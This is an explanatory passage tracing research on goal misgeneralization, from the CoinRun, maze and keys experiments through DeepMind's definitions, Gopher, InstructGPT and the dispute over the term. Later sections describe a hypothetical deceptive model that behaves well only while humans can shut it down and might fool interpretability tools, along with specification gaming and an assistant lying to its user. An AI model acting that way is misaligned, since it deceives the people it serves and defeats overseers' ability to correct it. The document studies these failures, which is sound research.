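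Koch and Langosco therefore gave up the clean division and placed failures of robustness on a spectrum. At one end, the system's capabilities do not generalize, and at the other, it remains capable but its "objective" does not generalize. A robot that reaches the lift in simple buildings but gets stuck where the corridor turns twice would be somewhere in between. Koch and Langosco accepted that the boundary was technically fuzzy, but thought the two ends differed enough to make the distinction useful. Like Christiano and Mikulik, they thought failures were more dangerous when the system remained capable.

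One commenter still thought that every robustness failure could be interpreted as a failure of the objective, and asked for an example of a capability failure that could not be interpreted this way. No such example exists under the definition based on perfect IRL, but the intentional stance allows one, because a robot that moves at random has no goal that helps predict where it will go. A spectrum needs only clear cases at each end, so it doesn't require a formula for the cases between them. However, Koch and Langosco offered no way to measure a system's position on the spectrum, so two researchers could still disagree about the robot that gets stuck at the second turn.

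### The dispute over the name

Koch and Langosco could have called their results the first demonstration of "inner misalignment", but they chose the term "objective robustness" because many readers associated inner alignment with mesa-optimization. They had no evidence that their agents searched internally for plans, and did not want anyone to think they had found the first mesa-optimizer. They were not completely satisfied with their own term either, and wanted the field to agree on language that would be clear to other machine-learning researchers, who already knew about ordinary robustness failures.

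One commenter preferred to use "inner alignment" broadly, for all failures of objective robustness, and to call the narrower kind "mesa optimization failures". That usage would leave open whether a system without mesa-optimization could fail in a seriously harmful way. The commenter added that people disagreed about whether humans count as mesa-optimizers. Hubinger had said in the earlier discussion of his definitions that they probably do but are not a central example.

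In *Re-Define Intent Alignment?*, Demski questioned how the word "intent" was being used. He argued that a behavioral objective is a fact about what a system brings about, so it was unclear why Hubinger separated intent alignment from impact alignment. He proposed that "intent" should refer to the mesa-objective, so that inner and outer alignment together would imply intent alignment. The terms would then be easier to teach, but they would apply only to systems with a mesa-objective. One commenter objected that, like Shah, they did not expect mesa-optimizers to appear in practice, and asked for a concept of intent that also covered messier and partly conflicting internal goals. Later that month, Demski wrote that objective robustness was what he actually meant by the inner alignment problem. He found it unfortunate that the established term referred only to mesa-optimizers, and was not sure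 what to do about it.

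## The CoinRun experiments and the change of name, 2021 to 2022

In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues had no real example of a trained system that kept its skills while pursuing the wrong goal. In 2021, Jack Koch, Lauro Langosco, Jacob Pfau, James Le and Lee Sharkey produced four examples through AI Safety Camp, a program that forms teams for research projects. In the June 2021 post about the experiments, jbkjr and Langosco wrote that the problem might already seem obvious to many people in AI alignment. They hoped to convince other machine-learning researchers that it existed, especially those who study out-of-distribution robustness. They wanted their examples to draw attention to the problem, as a well-known clip of the boat-racing game CoastRunners had done for badly chosen rewards.

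Two of the four experiments implemented earlier proposals. Hubinger had suggested a test in a maze, and Matthew Barnett had described a game of keys and chests in a 2019 post called "A simple environment for showing mesa misalignment". Sharkey devised the experiment that became the standard example, which uses the video game CoinRun.

### A coin at the end of the level

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun to measure how well trained agents play levels they have not seen. A character starts at the far left of a level and must get past monsters and other obstacles to a single coin at the far right. The coin is the only source of reward. The level ends when the character takes the coin, hits an obstacle or reaches the limit of 1,000 steps. A program generates the levels, so the supply is practically unlimited.

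This design tests whether an agent's skill carries over to new levels, but not whether its goal does. The coin is always at the right-hand end, so an agent that has learned to reach the end gets the same score as one that has learned to get the coin.

Langosco and colleagues trained their agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps with Proximal Policy Optimization, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. This took about thirty hours on one graphics processor. The agent was a neural network that saw only the current frame and had no memory of earlier ones. The researchers then moved the coin to random places that the character could reach. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. Agents trained with different random seeds behaved the same way, as did an agent that other researchers had trained and published.

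For comparison, Langosco and colleagues showed in their conference slides how a capability failure can occur in the same game. They changed the contrast of the picture, which corrupted what the agent saw.

An agent that ignores the coin can still collect it often, because a character crossing the level tends to run into it on the way. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the training and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places, and it collected the coin in 59.13% of them. A simple script that switched at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down and right collected it in 55.50%. The researchers suggest the trained agent did slightly better only because it had learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck.

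The agent's behavior after it misses a coin is more informative than this score. In one level, Armstrong and colleagues saw it run past the coin and then jump against the right-hand wall indefinitely, with the coin still visible behind it. In another, it stayed on the left and never got past the monsters. The agent failed to collect the coin in both levels, but only the first failure is good evidence about its goal.

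Langosco and colleagues used a different baseline, an estimate of how often an agent would miss the coin if it could not see it. Even agents trained with the coin always at the end missed it less often than this. The coin may have attracted these agents slightly, or some may have died before reaching the end, since such levels do not count as goal failures. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that their score is quite different from the earlier one, and report that a member of the earlier team confirmed that the two teams had used different baselines.

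### Moving the coin in some training levels

Langosco and colleagues also trained a series of agents, varying the share of training levels with a randomly placed coin from 0% to 20%. They counted goal failures, in which the agent misses the coin but reaches the end of the level, and capability failures, in which it dies or gets stuck before reaching the coin or the end.

Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced goal failures, and higher percentages reduced them further. The results appear as a graph without exact figures, but adamShimi, a reader of the June 2021 post, estimated from it that random placement in 2% of levels had cut the rate of goal failures to about a third.

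The same reader noticed that capability failures became more common as the coin moved more often. He wondered whether the agents had learned that they needed to do something more complicated than go right, but had not become competent enough to do it. If so, the remedy partly replaced one kind of failure with the other. The overall size of this effect is hard to judge because the paper measures goal failures on levels with random coins and capability failures on training levels, where the coin is usually at the end, so the two rates cannot be added together. An agent that played ordinary levels well but got stuck whenever the coin was somewhere unusual would barely raise either rate.

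Surprisingly little evidence was enough to change what the agents learned. If the 2% setting also used 100,000 levels, about 2,000 of them had a randomly placed coin. Armstrong's script missed the coin in about 45% of such levels. At that rate, an agent that always went right would have missed the coin in about 900 levels and lost less than 1% of its possible reward.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, reproduced the CoinRun failure and tried another remedy. They varied the coin's position in training, but only within the rightmost 20% of each level. Sometimes placing the coin away from the wall was enough to produce an agent that could find coins anywhere in a level. Importance weighting could not have achieved this, because no training example had the coin on the left or in the middle.

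### Cheese, colors and keys

In the second experiment, the agent is a mouse that must find a piece of cheese in a maze. A program generates a new maze each time. Langosco and colleagues always put the cheese in the upper right corner during training and put it in random places during testing. The trained mouse ignored the cheese and went to the corner.

More varied training helped here too, but much more slowly. The researchers placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner, and as they enlarged the region, the agent did better in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere. They were somewhat surprised that it kept relying on the corner until the region was quite large, even though the corner was by then no longer a reliable guide to the cheese. The contrast with CoinRun suggests that developers cannot assume a little variation will be enough, even in simple games.

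In the third experiment, the agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze. It then had to choose between a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. In 102 trials, excluding those where it had to pass through the red line to reach the gem, it chose the gem 89% of the time, following color rather than shape.

Whether this was a failure depends on what the designers wanted. In training, the object was always both yellow and a line, and the reward did not indicate which mattered. Langosco and colleagues describe the result as goal misgeneralization only if the agent is meant to collect lines. If the designers wanted yellow objects, the same agent succeeded 89% of the time. This is like the parable of the tank classifier, except that here the training data do not favor either interpretation.

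Barnett's game of keys and chests is different again because the proxy was never perfect. The agent moves through a maze collecting keys, uses up one key for each chest it opens, and is rewarded only for opening chests. In training, there were twice as many chests as keys, so almost any key was worth collecting. Half of the keys were useless in testing, where there were twice as many keys as chests, but the agent usually went out of its way to collect them all before opening the remaining chests.

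Suppose a test maze has eight keys and four chests. The agent needs only four keys, and the other four bring no reward. Collecting the extra keys first also delays the reward from the chests. The discount factor in training was 0.999 per step, so a chest opened 100 steps late is worth about 10% less.

The agent's goal in this game is less clear than in CoinRun. In the June 2021 post, jbkjr and Langosco described it as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. adamShimi asked whether "collect all the keys and then open all the chests" would describe it equally well. An agent with that goal would earn the full reward given enough time, so its main problem would be slowness. The agent also sometimes spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many it was carrying. This could be evidence of a strong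 preference for keys, but it could equally be a failure of perception, which is a matter of competence.

### What the actor and the critic learned

The networks in these experiments had two outputs. The *actor* chose the next move, and the *critic* estimated how much reward was still to come. Training used the critic's estimates to improve the actor, but the critic did not choose moves itself, so the actor could learn to move toward outcomes other than those the critic rated highly.

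"Understanding RL Vision", an earlier study by Jacob Hilton and others, had examined a CoinRun agent with the coin in its usual place. In that study, the critic's estimate appeared to rise partly because of the coin, which seems to conflict with the finding that the agent ignores it. jbkjr and Langosco applied the same tools to levels with the coin in random places, where the coin generally no longer raised the estimate. One feature of the network had seemed to detect coins in the earlier study, but in the new levels coins were spread over several features, some of which also involved buzzsaws or colored ground. jbkjr and Langosco considered these results somewhat inconclusive. They got a clearer result from a simpler test, in which they tracked the critic's estimate through one whole game. The estimate rose far more when the character was about to reach the right-hand wall than when the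 coin was in view.

Hilton commented on the post and agreed that there was "no doubt" that the agent was best described as trying to reach the end of the level. But he gave several reasons for caution about the analysis of the network:

- CoinRun exists in two slightly different versions. The published agent had learned on one, and the test levels came from the other, so they were more unfamiliar to it than the team may have realized.
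- The team had used the unfamiliar levels both to select the most important features and to measure how much those features affected the critic. A coin feature might still have had some effect but been too weak to be selected.
- A weaker effect could mean that the network detected the coin less well or that the critic gave it less importance once detected. He thought it was probably a mixture of both.
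- The method illustrates each feature with the most extreme examples, so a feature can appear to be about coins even if coins affect it only slightly.

In the later paper, Langosco and colleagues concluded that the actor and the critic had learned different proxies. The critic had learned to value the end of the level, while the actor had learned to move in one direction. Further experiments supported "move right" over "move to the wall" as a description of the actor's behavior. They wrote that the wall appeared to matter more to the critic than the coin did, but that the coin might also have some influence.

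The part of the network that evaluated situations and the part that acted favored different things, which makes "the agent's goal" hard to describe simply. The results support Koch and Langosco's choice of a behavioral definition, since the CoinRun agent has no obvious mesa-objective but still goes competently to the wrong place.

### From objective robustness to goal misgeneralization

The paper on these experiments went through seven versions between May 2021 and January 2023. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) website lists it for 2021 under its original title, *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, with only Langosco and Sharkey as authors. They described objective robustness failures as a type of out-of-distribution robustness failure that poses different risks from the robustness problems researchers usually study.

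By ICML 2022, Langosco and colleagues had retitled their paper *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The abstract in the proceedings defined the new term in almost the same way as the old one, and still called the phenomenon a type of robustness failure. The conference's page for the paper lists "DL: Robustness" (DL for deep learning) as its first keyword. So in 2022, the new name did not yet mean that the problem was outside robustness research. The January 2023 version changed "robustness failure" to "generalization failure".

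In a footnote to that last version, Langosco and colleagues say they took the new term from Rohin Shah and his co-authors, whose own paper was then forthcoming, but they do not say there why they preferred it. One advantage is that the new term names the failure itself, whereas "objective robustness" names a desirable property. A disadvantage, which a participant in a later forum discussion pointed out, is that "misgeneralization" suggests there is some natural, correct way to generalize. In the maze with the yellow gem, one way of generalizing is correct only because the designers prefer it.

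Some of the team's claims became more precise and others more modest. In 2021, the team argued that objective robustness was "a natural category" because its failures had distinct causes and posed distinct problems, but acknowledged that a better classification might replace theirs. The 2022 proceedings paper by Langosco and colleagues claimed to demonstrate that goal misgeneralization could be a significant issue even when capability failures were rare. The final version said only that the experiments "showcase" it. David Krueger, who joined the project after the first version, proposed the formal definition that replaced the informal one of 2021.

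### The definition for reinforcement learning

According to Langosco and colleagues, goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent trained on a reward R is placed in a changed environment and gets a low reward there "because it continues to act capably yet appears to optimize a different reward", R′. They call R the *intended objective* and R′ the *behavioral objective*. The definition requires low reward, so if an agent behaves badly but still scores well on R, the problem is that R is the wrong reward.

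They suggest two conditions that are necessary but not sufficient for goal misgeneralization. Training must be varied enough for the agent to learn skills that still work after the environment changes, since otherwise it may only memorize sequences of moves. There must also be a proxy that matches the intended objective during training but not after the change. They consider both conditions easy to meet in real problems, so whether goal misgeneralization occurs depends mostly on whether the agent's inductive biases favor the proxy. One possible reason for such a bias is that a proxy can give more frequent feedback than the real goal, just as finding food is a more frequent signal than having descendants.

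The formal version tries to specify what "act capably" means. It uses an idea that Laurent Orseau and two co-authors had published in 2018, which is to compare two explanations of a system's behavior. In one, the system is an *agent* that pursues some objective. In the other, it is a *device* that follows a fixed rule. Let τ be a trajectory, the record of what the system did. The probability of τ under each explanation is

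p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p_dev(τ | d) η_dev(d).

The first line multiplies the probability that an agent with objective R would produce τ by a prior weight η_agt(R), and sums this over every R on a list. The second does the same for every device d. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if its reward in the new environment is low and p_agt(τ) is, on average, greater than p_dev(τ).

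This avoids the problem that every policy is optimal for the reward R_π, which rewards the system for acting as it does. A robot that circles the entrance can now count as a device. But this works only if the list of objectives excludes R_π or gives it little weight. Armstrong and Mindermann had shown that assumptions about plausible goals are necessary, and in this definition the two lists and their weights supply those assumptions.

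Orseau joined the project and tested the definition on a grid of 20 by 20 cells, with four kinds of trajectory that the researchers constructed themselves:

| Trajectory | What the system does | Where the intended goal is |
|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | Takes the shortest path to a fixed cell | At that cell |
| Goal misgeneralization | Takes the shortest path to the same fixed cell | At a random cell |
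| Capability failure | Moves at random, but follows a memorized path if it comes across it | At the fixed cell |
| Robust agent | Takes the shortest path to the intended goal | At a random cell |

Each possible objective was to reach a particular accessible cell, and all the objectives had equal weight. A device could detect only the kind of cell directly ahead, such as an empty cell or a wall, and it had a fixed move for each kind. Both agents and devices sometimes moved at random instead, and the calculation averaged over possible rates of random movement. Langosco and colleagues report that the test supported their definition.

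To see why it can work, suppose a system moves six cells east and then six north across an open floor. An agent heading for the right cell, with a suitable rule for choosing between equally short paths, would take this route with a probability of about 0.10. There are about 400 possible goals, so this contributes about 1 in 4,000 to p_agt. A device has only one move for empty cells, so it can match at most six of the twelve steps. Even with the most favorable amount of randomness, it would produce the route with a probability of only about 1 in 3 million, so the system is clearly an agent.

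Now suppose the system moves twelve cells straight east to the far wall. A quarter of all devices move east whenever the cell ahead is empty, so p_dev is about 0.10/4, or 1 in 40. An agent would take the same route for at most about twenty goals, the cells in the last column, so p_agt is about 1 in 200. The system is now more likely to be a device, so its failure to reach a goal elsewhere would not count as goal misgeneralization.

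This is awkward because "move right" is the proxy that the CoinRun agent learned. A device this simple could not get past obstacles, as the agent has to, but a longer list of devices might include one that moves right and jumps over them. The formal definition does not specify how long the list should be, and the test used constructed paths rather than trained networks. The case that the CoinRun agent has a goal still rests on people watching it and finding "it wants to get to the end" a good description.

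Langosco later wrote in a forum discussion that the definition was flawed in many ways. An agent's goal might concern things outside the environment in which the reward is defined, so the goal and the reward would not be the same kind of object. Langosco also questioned the assumption that the reward has a definite value beyond the training distribution, but knew of no other definition without comparable flaws. The second problem, which also applies to the sensor on the wall by the lift, hardly arises in CoinRun, because the game's rules still reward the coin wherever it is.

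### What more varied training can and cannot fix

The experiments answered one of the doubts about the category by showing that trained networks can keep their skills in a changed environment while no longer pursuing the goal they appeared to have learned, and that an observer can distinguish this from a loss of skill. The team acknowledged in the 2021 version that this does not prove such failures will occur in problems that matter.

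Distinct causes are harder to see in the results. In the same version, the team later cited as Langosco and colleagues wrote that models tend to generalize badly because they learn *spurious correlations*, links between a feature and the right answer that hold only in training. They added that a model can generalize badly either incapably or capably, with notably different consequences. On this account, the two kinds of failure share a cause but differ in their effects, which is close to what nostalgebraist had argued in 2020.

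The remedy was also familiar. Amodei and colleagues had recommended training on several distributions in 2016, and the CoinRun agent improved when 2% of its training levels had the coin away from the end. But the experiments show that it matters what varies. The agent had already trained on 100,000 different levels, which gave it robust skills, but the coin was at the end of every one. An engineer who saw only a low score might have added more levels of the same kind, while knowing that the agent was competent but went to the wrong place would suggest moving the coin.

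That advice depends on someone noticing the coincidence. Armstrong and colleagues tried to remove this requirement with a proprietary algorithm called ACE. Their agent explored fifty levels with randomly placed coins, without receiving any rewards, and produced two hypotheses about what the reward had been for, which corresponded to reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end. A person could then choose between them by looking at two pictures. After further training on the chosen hypothesis, the agent collected the coin in 71.70% of levels, compared with 59.13% for the ordinary agent. An agent that pursued both hypotheses, without a person choosing, collected it in 65.42%.

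This is close to what Taylor and colleagues had wanted in 2016, a system that asks a person when its training data are ambiguous. The title of Armstrong's paper describes the problem as solved, but the paper's best agent failed to collect the coin in more than a quarter of the levels. The agent also needed access to the new environment before the final test, which developers may not have if they want to prevent even the first failure.

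An agent that misgeneralizes may have several goals rather than a single wrong one. In *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, Dorn et al. trained agents in a simple environment where the reward was consistent with several goals. The agents generally pursued a mixture of these goals, and the choice between them was often inexplicable. Dorn et al. suggest that subtle features of the environment may determine which goal an agent pursues. If so, an agent that goes to the right place in a few tests may still go elsewhere when its surroundings look slightly different.

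## Goal misgeneralization as the counterpart of specification gaming

Langosco and colleagues had defined goal misgeneralization by contrasting it with failures of competence. In October 2022, researchers at DeepMind published *Goal Misgeneralization: Why Correct Specifications Aren't Enough For Correct Goals*. The paper contrasted goal misgeneralization with *specification gaming*, in which a system scores well on a flawed objective in a way its designers did not intend.

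In both problems, a capable system pursues something its designers did not want. Specification gaming results from wrong feedback, as with the delivery robot that earned its reward by tipping parcels out at the entrance. Goal misgeneralization occurs even though all the feedback was correct, because more than one goal was consistent with it. Amodei and colleagues made much the same distinction in 2016, between a wrong objective and a failure to learn a correct one. The DeepMind team narrowed the second category to cases where the system remains competent.

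This contrast helped reach people who thought of misaligned AI mainly as a problem of badly chosen rewards. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022), a summary for general readers, presents goal misgeneralization as the subtler way to get an undesired goal. But the team kept the problem within robustness research, calling it a strict subset of generalization failures and listing distribution shift, underspecification and spurious correlations as names for the broader problem. They also extended the idea to any learning system, whether or not it uses reinforcement learning or searches internally.

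### What counts as a capability

*Goal Misgeneralization* bases its definition on ordinary misgeneralization, in which several settings of a model's weights fit the training data but training produces one that does badly on the test data.

Two further definitions identify failures that involve goals. A model is *capable* of a task in a given setting if developers can tune it to do the task well there much faster than they could train a model from scratch. Tuning could mean rewording its prompt or fine-tuning it on a little data. A model's behavior is *consistent with a goal* if it does the corresponding task well without any tuning. This definition doesn't require the model to represent the goal internally or want anything.

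Goal misgeneralization then occurs if three things are true in the test setting:

1. The model is capable of achieving the intended goal.
2. Its behavior is not consistent with that goal.
3. Its behavior is consistent with some other goal.

Langosco and colleagues had not required the first condition. Suppose the route to the mail room in the forty-first building includes a ramp that the delivery robot cannot climb, even with a little more training, so the robot goes to the lift instead. This could still be goal misgeneralization by their informal definition, because the robot acts capably and appears to pursue the wrong goal, but the DeepMind definition makes it a capability failure.

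A toy example without a neural network illustrates this most clearly. An assistant learns to book flights for a user, Alice, by finding weights on three features (cost, number of stops and whether the flight is at night) that explain her past choices. Alice dislikes all three, with true weights of −1 for cost, −5 for stops and −3 for night flights. But on both training occasions she chose the only non-stop flight on offer, which was a night flight. Weights of 1, −5 and 2 explain those choices just as well, and an assistant that learns them will book as though Alice likes expensive night flights. This assistant is still capable of booking the flights she wants, because someone could change its three weights, but it could never learn to minimize daytime flights in a multi-leg trip, because none of its features counts them.

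For a neural network, it is much less clear what tuning counts as quick, and the researchers call their definition of capability provisional. The third condition is also too weak on its own, because any system, even the robot that circles the entrance, is perfectly good at the task of behaving exactly as it does. When choosing examples, the team therefore required a *non-trivial* task on which the model gets a near-optimal score. They did not define "non-trivial", whereas Langosco and colleagues' formal definition used a list of plausible objectives to exclude such tasks.

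### Examples from simulated worlds

The main example in *Goal Misgeneralization* came from another DeepMind project, which trained agents to learn by watching others. An agent in a three-dimensional world full of obstacles must visit five colored spheres in an order that changes each episode. It earns a reward for visiting the correct next sphere and a penalty for visiting a wrong one, and it can observe its rewards. During training, an expert bot often visited the spheres in the right order and sometimes disappeared partway through. The agent learned to follow the bot and remember the order.

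The researchers then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that always went to a wrong sphere. The agent still followed it, collecting repeated penalties, and did far worse than an agent that moved at random. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. This is a failure of capability, and it lowers the score less because an agent that does nothing usually scores 0 or 1.

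The agent was never rewarded for following its partner as such, but training included a separate loss for predicting its partner's position, which may have made following easier to learn. It is also uncertain whether the agent meets the team's first condition. With an anti-expert, the agent should notice the penalties and find the correct order by trial and error. The team list its capabilities as moving through the environment and imitating another agent, and they did not test whether a little tuning would teach it to explore.

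In the *monster gridworld*, an agent gains 1 point for each apple it collects and loses 1 each time a monster catches it without a shield. If a monster hits a shielded agent, both the monster and the shield disappear. The grid starts with five monsters, five shields and five apples. The best strategy is to focus on shields while monsters remain and on apples once the monsters are gone.

The researchers trained some agents on 25-step episodes, in which monsters are almost always present, and tested them on 200-step episodes. In the longer episodes, the agents often destroyed every monster but kept collecting shields, which were by then useless. They collected more shields and fewer apples than agents trained on 200-step episodes. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had encountered enough situations without monsters to behave almost exactly like those trained on 200.

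This example differs from the invented delivery robot in two ways. First, the agents caused the distribution shift themselves by surviving long enough to win, without anyone changing the environment. Second, the training data contained evidence against the wrong goal, since apples brought rewards and shields never did, but that evidence was too weak to matter much in short episodes. The agents' behavior fell somewhere between always preferring shields and preferring them only when monsters were near, so their goal is harder to name than the CoinRun agent's.

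The *tree gridworld* has no separate test phase at all. An agent earns 1 point for each tree it chops, and learns continuously without the world ever being reset. When fewer than ten trees remain, the probability that a new one appears is

r = max(r_min, r_max × log(1 + n) / log(1 + n_max)),

where n is the number of trees standing, n_max is 10, r_max is 0.3 and r_min is one in a million. With nine trees standing, r is about 0.29. With one tree it is about 0.09, and with none it falls to one in a million. An agent that wants many trees in the long run must leave most of them standing.

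At first the agent chopped clumsily, so chopping faster always increased its reward. It then became good enough to clear the trees from nearly every copy of the world, and received almost no reward for a long period. Eventually it learned to leave trees alone when six or fewer remained, and the forest recovered. In other runs the researchers set r_min to zero, and the agent destroyed the forest permanently.

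To fit this into their definition, the team treat everything the agent has experienced so far as training data and the next situation as the test. Just before the collapse, the agent's experience was consistent with both "chop sustainably" and "chop as fast as possible". One forum commenter thought the examples looked more like capability failures, and was impressed that this agent needed only one mistake to learn the intended behavior. That is a fair description of the runs that recovered, but the runs with r_min at zero show that continual learning is not a general remedy, because a mistake can leave a system with nothing more to learn from.

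### Gopher and the image classifiers

The team's next example used Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters. They gave it a prompt with ten worked examples in which a computer asks the user for the value of each unknown in an expression such as x + y − 3, then evaluates the expression. Every worked example had exactly two unknowns. The team then gave Gopher expressions with zero to three unknowns.

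Gopher did well on expressions with one or three unknowns. When there were none, it still asked a question before answering. Given 6 + 2, for instance, it asked for the value of 6 and answered 8 only after the user supplied it. It did this even though the prompt included an instruction to give the answer when all the values were known. According to *Goal Misgeneralization*, Gopher's goal was to query the user at least once before answering.

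Gopher's "training" in this experiment consisted of reading ten examples, with no change to its weights. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the problem does not depend on rewards, but weaker evidence that the model has a goal. The commenter who doubted the other examples found it awkward to say that a language model has goals, and saw only faulty pattern-matching here. Under the intentional stance, we can say Gopher has a goal if doing so helps us predict its behavior. It helps a little, because we would then expect a question for any new sum, but we could make the same prediction from a rule such as "the first reply is always a question". The team could easily have checked the capability condition by adding one example without unknowns to the prompt, but did not report trying this.

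They also reinterpret several well-known mistakes by image classifiers. One classifier was more likely to call a skin lesion malignant if the picture included a ruler. Another predicted pneumonia partly from which hospital had taken the X-ray. Researchers deliberately trained a third on pictures of wolves in snow, and it then called any animal in snow a wolf. In each case, the team describe the capability as detecting image features and the unintended goal as detecting the ruler, the hospital or the snow.

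This is a large concession to nostalgebraist, who had argued that a classifier also stays competent when it measures redness accurately but applies the wrong rule. If a snow detector counts as goal misgeneralization, the category includes much of what machine-learning researchers already called spurious correlation.

### The hard case of InstructGPT

OpenAI fine-tuned its language model InstructGPT on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless. But when someone asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, it gave detailed advice, such as switching bar codes and befriending an employee. The original GPT-3 had responded to the same question with a list of other questions. The fine-tuning had therefore taught the model to answer questions without teaching it when to refuse.

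*Goal Misgeneralization* offers this as a "possible example". The team speculate that most of the fine-tuning questions were innocuous. If so, "give an informative answer" and "give an informative answer if it does no harm" would have earned the same rewards, and InstructGPT would have learned the first goal, much as the delivery robot learned to go to the lift.

But OpenAI had told its labelers to put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness during training, so they might have preferred the shoplifting advice to a refusal. If so, the model gave the kind of answer the feedback rewarded, and the specification was at fault. One of InstructGPT's creators guessed that the ratings of such answers had been noisy, with labelers divided over them. The DeepMind team concluded that it was still unclear whether this was specification gaming or goal misgeneralization.

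They suggested elsewhere that the answer depends on how the labelers would have reacted if the model had politely declined. If 55% of them would have preferred the refusal, the feedback would on average have favored the intended behavior, so this would be goal misgeneralization. If only 45% would have preferred it, this would be specification gaming. Yet if training contained no questions of this kind, the model, its training data and its advice to shoplifters could be identical in the two cases.

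The distinction is supposed to help developers choose a remedy. If the feedback was wrong, they should change the labelers' instructions, and if the training data had too few harmful questions, they should add more. InstructGPT would probably have needed both remedies, because labelers who rewarded harmful answers would have done the same on any added questions, and better instructions would not have helped with questions the labelers never saw. The team expected such cases to become harder to classify as systems grow more complicated.

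### The intended model and the deceptive model

None of these examples is dangerous. To connect them with catastrophic risk, the team compares two imagined systems, both very knowledgeable and intelligent. A1, the *intended model*, does the task as its designers want. A2, the *deceptive model*, has some undesired goal and knows that people may shut it down if it behaves badly, so it behaves well for as long as they are able to shut it down.

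A1 and A2 act identically in training, so any score based only on their actions is the same for both. Shah and colleagues infer that either could result from training, even if the specification rewards only intended behavior. Hubinger and colleagues had described deceptive alignment in 2019 as a possibility for mesa-optimizers. Shah and colleagues place it in the same framework as CoinRun and drop the requirement that the model search internally. They also show that a perfect reward would not rule out deception, which matters to anyone who hopes to solve alignment by improving rewards.

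We can't infer much about A2 from CoinRun, however. Placing the coin elsewhere in a few levels made the agent lose reward when it pursued the wrong goal, and training then mostly removed that goal. A2 would behave well in any situation that it recognized as training, so more varied training might never make it lose reward for its goal. The comparison also doesn't show how likely A2 is, because inductive biases might strongly favor one of the two models even though the score can't distinguish them. *Goal Misgeneralization* acknowledges that this way of looking at the problem doesn't predict which goal a model will learn.

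A2 has a weakness that the CoinRun agent lacks, because it must know that its designers would object to what it is doing. The team suggest looking for this knowledge with *interpretability* tools, which analyze a network's internal computations. They also suggest *debate*, in which one AI system earns rewards for exposing flaws in what another has done. They warn that a model might learn to deceive the interpretability tools too.

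A less exotic example is an assistant that schedules Alice's social life. Before the COVID-19 pandemic she tended to meet friends in restaurants, so the assistant learned to book restaurants rather than to arrange what she prefers. During the pandemic she asks for a video call, and the assistant talks her out of it by lying about vaccines. The absence of a pandemic was one of countless conditions that did not vary during training, along with the absence of a major war and the low price of clean water in rich countries. Developers who want more varied data would have to anticipate all such conditions, and the team note that developers often fail to do this even for image classifiers.

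The team designed many of the experiments to produce the failure, so they are weak evidence of how often it happens. The partner-following agent is better evidence, since nobody set out to make it misbehave. In a forum discussion, a reader concluded that competent misgeneralization occurs in odd circumstances but is not the default. One of the researchers agreed that this was true of systems at the time, but expected it to change as systems became more capable and general.

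### The dispute over the word

The new name soon attracted criticism. Nate Soares (2023) argued in *Misgeneralization as a misnomer* that people were using it for two problems with different solutions. In both of his examples, an AI tells jokes and buys flowers during training and seems to want people to be happy.

One AI pursues something like happiness, but its concept of happiness differs from ours in extreme cases. Once it is powerful enough, it locks people in cells and drugs them with opiates. The other AI never pursued happiness but had a mixture of other drives, such as drives for energy and memory, that happened to produce pleasant behavior in training. With more power, the balance among these drives shifts, and it spends most of the universe's resources on things that have little to do with people.

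To prevent the opiate cells, designers would need to transmit the right concept, including its edge cases, while preventing the mixture of drives would require getting the AI to care about a single concept in the first place. Soares thought "misgeneralization" was misleading for both outcomes, especially the mixture of drives, which he compared to human evolution. Our ancestors were never aiming at reproductive fitness, so they had no concept of it to extend wrongly when condoms appeared.

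Soares worried that lumping the problems together makes both too easy to dismiss. Someone might say that a smarter AI would surely know what people mean by happiness. Soares agreed that GPT-4 could already explain what is wrong with the opiate plan, but an AI can understand a concept without pursuing it.

Lauro Langosco replied that the opiate AI was not an example of goal misgeneralization. If designers reward an agent for making people happy and it does so by drugging them, it is still doing well on its training objective. Langosco called this *misspecification* and reserved "misgeneralization" for the AI with mixed drives. The reply follows from the definition, which requires low reward, but it assumes that the reward would count a drugged prisoner as happy. If the reward came from people judging each outcome, they would presumably have scored this one very low, and the opiate AI would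 fit Langosco's definition. Another commenter similarly felt that it mattered whether the prisoners really were happy.

The AI with mixed drives does not fit perfectly either. The DeepMind definition requires behavior consistent with some other goal, and the team looked for examples with a near-optimal score on a non-trivial task. An AI whose behavior is a shifting compromise between many drives might not score well on any task simple enough to name. One commenter doubted any real boundary between Soares's two cases, and saw a single wrong goal and a thousand competing ones as points on a spectrum.

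Much of the remaining discussion of *Misgeneralization as a misnomer* was about the prefix "mis-". Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, took "generalization" to be a neutral term for the fact that an agent receives rewards in some situations and then acts in others. He took "mis-" to express the programmer's judgment, as when someone says that their software did the wrong thing. He thought Soares was treating generalization as a mental move that the agent makes and can get wrong by its own standards.

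Another participant accepted this reading but still thought the word suggested "some natural correct generalization", and proposed *malgeneralization* for an outcome that people merely dislike. Byrnes was not convinced it would be an improvement. Its proposer admitted that readers might think it was short for "malicious generalization", and it did not replace the original term in the discussion.

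The objection has some practical force, because a developer who thinks of the intended goal as the natural one may expect a model to learn it unless something goes wrong. But in the flight example, Alice's real preferences are only one of many sets of weights that fit the data. A defender of the term replied to Soares that the goal that misgeneralizes is the *behavioral* one, which observers use to predict the system. On this view, the term applies even if the CoinRun agent never had a concept of coins. People described the agent as pursuing the coin, and that description no longer predicted its behavior once the coin moved.

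### Sorting failures into outer and inner

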